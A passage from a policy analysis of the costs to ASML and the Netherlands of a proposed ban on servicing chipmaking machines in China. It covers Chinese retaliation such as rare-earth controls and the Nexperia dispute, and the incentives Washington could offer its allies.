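The loss would be about 12% of ASML's revenue without resales and 7% with them. Banks have published similar figures. JPMorgan estimates a 10% fall in 2028, according to Nieuws.nl's *Analisten* (2026), and expects earnings per share to fall by about 12%. Bank of America estimated that a full ban would cut revenue by 14–15% and operating profit by 16–17%, before counting extra sales elsewhere, according to *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?*. Bank of America based its estimate on China's larger share of sales in 2025.

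ASML could also lose sales that the ban did not directly cover. In JPMorgan's worst case, Chinese demand for less advanced equipment falls by about a third, because a factory that cannot get immersion machines needs less of the other equipment. That would add about €1.1 billion to the loss. IO+ reports that up to $9 billion of sales could be at risk, but ASML would lose that much only if it had to leave China almost entirely.

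Resale is the most uncertain assumption. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reports that customers keep raising their forecasts of how many machines they will need. ASML's managers do not expect to meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and customers' long-term prepayments have nearly tripled this year to €9.3 billion, according to 虎嗅网. If this continues, ASML could resell almost every machine and lose little more than the servicing revenue, but in a slump it could resell few of them. A sales ban would therefore cost the Netherlands unusually little now, but the AI boom may end while the ban is still in force, which would raise the cost.

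### How China can retaliate

Beijing can retaliate against a country by withholding minerals and components, refusing to buy its goods, discouraging tourism there, or punishing its companies under Chinese law. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees this year under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML's servicing contracts would be an obvious target.

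China came closest to punishing the allies' own tool controls in July 2023. Three days after the Dutch government published its rule on immersion machines, Beijing announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optical equipment. But the requirement applied to every country and did not name the Netherlands, so Beijing may have been responding to the United States. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with severe retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools. Toyota privately feared that China would cut off minerals needed to make cars.

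Such threats may partly explain the allies' reluctance over servicing, but three larger disputes since 2025 are better evidence of how much Chinese retaliation can cost.

### The rare-earth controls of 2025

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and makes an even larger share of the strong magnets that contain them. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and related magnets. The tariffs were the immediate cause, but the requirement covered exports to every country.

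European companies soon ran short of rare earths. In June 2025 CLEPA, the European car-parts association, said that China had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of licence applications suppliers had submitted. Several European factories and production lines had stopped. The European Union had no part in the American tariffs and was a target of them.

American export controls were a more direct cause of China's second round of restrictions, in October 2025, which came ten days after the American rule on subsidiaries. China added five more elements and claimed authority over some foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. It planned to decide case by case whether to allow exports for making advanced chips and chipmaking tools. Beijing had adapted the American idea of controlling products made abroad and could have used it against ASML. It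 suspended this round under the truce with Washington but kept the April licensing requirements.

Reiners concludes that Beijing made sure European companies were caught up in its dispute with the United States. An ally deciding whether to join a new control may resent being harmed by American decisions, but it also learns that refusing to join would not fully protect it. Only the additional retaliation that joining would provoke should therefore count against the control.

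### Nexperia and the missing car chips

Nexperia makes simple chips that cost a few cents each, and a car may contain hundreds of them. It makes the circuits on wafers in Germany and Britain, but finishes and packages about 70% of its chips in China. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law that no government had used before to take power over the company's main decisions. A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and transferred control of the Chinese owner's shares to a trustee.

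China had already responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese factory from exporting, and within weeks carmakers were running out of chips. Honda, which had nothing to do with the dispute, stopped a factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. In November it forecast that the shortage would reduce its annual profit by 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion. That is more than half of what ASML would lose each year in the estimate with resales.

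Beijing agreed in late October to let exports resume after Trump's talks with Xi, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026). It then exempted chips for civilian use, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. But the struggle over Nexperia continued. Its Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese factory, which looked for Chinese suppliers instead. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation of Nexperia and kept Zhang suspended.

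Export controls were part of the background because American officials had warned about Nexperia's chief executive. But Beijing was responding to the Dutch takeover, and the dispute did not concern ASML. The takeover set off a shortage, and the Netherlands needed an agreement between Washington and Beijing to end it. A Dutch minister considering a servicing ban will want to know whether Washington would help again, and for how long.

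### Chinese pressure on Japan

On 7 November 2025 Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which would allow Japan to use force under Japanese law. Beijing demanded that she withdraw the remark, and she refused. China advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and stopped imports of Japanese seafood, which had just resumed. Chinese visits to Japan in December were down almost half from a year earlier.

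China moved on to industry in January 2026. It banned exports to Japan of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) if they were for military users or could strengthen Japan's armed forces. The next day it opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used in chipmaking. In February it banned dual-use exports to 20 Japanese organisations, including parts of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, and put another 20 on a watch list.

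China put pressure on Japan over Takaichi's remark about Taiwan, not over Japan's controls on chipmaking tools. The episode still gives Japan reasons both for and against restricting more tools. Japanese ministers have seen that Beijing will keep up pressure on a single US ally for months. But they also have another reason to fear a stronger China, and Japan may have less to lose from new restrictions if China is already punishing it.

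None of the three disputes began because an ally had restricted chipmaking tools. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their controls several times between 2023 and 2025 without facing anything comparable. This suggests that modest controls carry a low risk of retaliation, but it is weaker evidence about a ban on servicing, which would damage factories that China has already paid for.

### What Washington could offer

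The United States could compensate ASML for lost sales, but it has made no public offer to do so. Such a payment would be hard to defend in either the United States or the Netherlands. Gore-Langton reports that ASML earned €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so American taxpayers would be compensating the shareholders of one of Europe's most profitable companies. ASML would also have a reason to exaggerate its lost sales. Payments might make more sense for its smaller suppliers, which have a harder time finding new customers.

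A purchase guarantee would be cheaper while demand is strong. The United States and its partners could promise to buy up to 35 immersion machines a year, at €60 million each, if ASML could not sell them elsewhere. This would cost nothing while ASML had enough other buyers, but in a slump it could cost up to €2.1 billion a year, less whatever the governments recovered by reselling the machines. The guarantee would not replace lost servicing income. Washington has not publicly offered one, and if it did, it would have to find factories that could use the machines.

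Shared stockpiles would reduce the losses that Chinese retaliation causes in other industries. If European carmakers had six months of magnets and simple chips in reserve, a short export ban would do less damage, and governments would have time to negotiate. Stockpiles are less useful against a ban that lasts for years. Simple chips also come in thousands of types, and a carmaker that lacks one type may still have to stop production.

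Some work on stockpiles has begun. In October 2025 the United States and Japan agreed to consider complementary reserves of critical minerals. In February 2026 Trump announced Project Vault, a mineral reserve backed by a $10 billion government loan, but it was set up to supply manufacturers in the United States. Giving allies access to it would be a useful incentive, especially if Washington guaranteed that access during a dispute over export controls.

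Governments could also agree to respond together when China punishes one of them. The G7 created a platform in 2023 to coordinate against economic coercion, but its members promised to consult and did not commit to retaliate or share losses. After China blocked Lithuanian exports in 2021, the US Export-Import Bank offered $600 million in credit, mainly to help Lithuanian buyers purchase American goods. The offer did little for Lithuanian exporters that had lost their Chinese customers.

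The United States could make a firmer promise without spending much money. It could agree not to settle a dispute with China until China had also lifted its measures against allies that joined the controls. Trump would probably dislike this limit on his freedom to bargain, but the limit would make the promise valuable to the Dutch government, because China would find it harder to offer the United States relief while continuing to punish the Netherlands.

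Washington has used tariff relief more than any other incentive. Its trade deals with the EU and Malaysia paired lower tariffs with promises on technology security, though neither included a Dutch ban on servicing. In July 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that trade in semiconductor equipment would be tariff-free in both directions, but the joint statement the following month did not list it among the exempt goods. An exemption would help ASML sell to American factories, but it would feel more like lifting a penalty than giving a reward, since the United States had only recently imposed the tariff.

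The U.S. Senate has added little to these offers. Ricketts and Kim mention "positive incentives" twice in their bill, once in a non-binding statement of Congress's views and once in a requirement that officials outline and assess incentives in a briefing 90 days after the bill becomes law. The bill includes no money, purchases or tariff relief, so officials could meet the requirement without offering any incentives.

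### Should allies pay for their own security?

Many Americans would object to compensating allies at all. If China's access to advanced chips threatens the Netherlands and Japan too, they gain from the controls and should bear some of the cost. The United States also helps to defend both countries. Nobody compensated the American toolmakers that had to stop servicing advanced Chinese factories in 2022, and ChinaTalk notes that Washington restricted them assuming allies would follow.

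This argument also has a commercial version. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, told Het Financieele Dagblad that China would use ASML's machines to develop competitors that would eventually take ASML's customers, IO+ reports. If he is right, a ban would cost ASML only the sales it could make before Chinese machines replaced its own. ASML thinks a ban would make that happen sooner. Both could be right, and a few more years of sales would still be worth billions of euros.

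The objection is partly right. An ally should be willing to bear costs up to the value of the security it gains, so compensation needs to cover only the rest. But the Netherlands and the United States value this security differently. Reiners argues that Europe even benefits when Chinese companies compete with closed American models. A Dutch government could value keeping chips from the Chinese army and still see little benefit in protecting OpenAI's lead.

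Shareholders around the world would bear most of ASML's losses from a ban. ASML paid about 18% of its pre-tax income in tax in 2025, so if a ban cost it €1.6 billion in profit, governments would lose less than €300 million a year in tax. For the Dutch state, the larger risks are probably Chinese retaliation against other companies and the loss of influence over Beijing. Prime Minister Rob Jetten describes ASML's technology as one of the few for which both the Americans and the Chinese depend on Europe, Pascoe reports. If ASML stopped servicing machines in China, the Netherlands would lose the influence it gets from being able to threaten that step.

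This suggests that Washington should focus less on compensating ASML and more on protecting the allies from retaliation. A joint response and access to reserves would reduce the risk for carmakers and other companies that gain nothing directly from the controls. The Dutch public might also accept these measures more easily than a payment that seemed to buy Dutch export policy.

### How much American dominance adds to the cost

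Good evidence supports the fourth premise, that the pursuit of American dominance gives allies reasons to refuse cooperation. Washington's rankings, tariffs and chip sales to China all gave allies reason to doubt they would share in an American victory.

But even if the United States sought a joint win instead, the largest costs of a servicing ban would remain. ASML would lose Chinese revenue, and China would have reasons to retaliate. Without help with these costs, the Netherlands might refuse even a partner it trusted completely. The allies have restricted EUV machines and the newest immersion machines, despite their complaints about American policy, because those controls cost them less and served their own interests.

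The premise is therefore true, but it explains only part of the allies' reluctance. When the United States pursues dominance, allies need more compensation to cooperate because they value the controls less and trust American promises less. Washington also becomes less likely to provide that compensation. An administration that measures victory by American market share has little reason to spend money or political effort on a Dutch company's losses. If it counted ASML's strength as part of the victory, it would have to treat those losses as its own.
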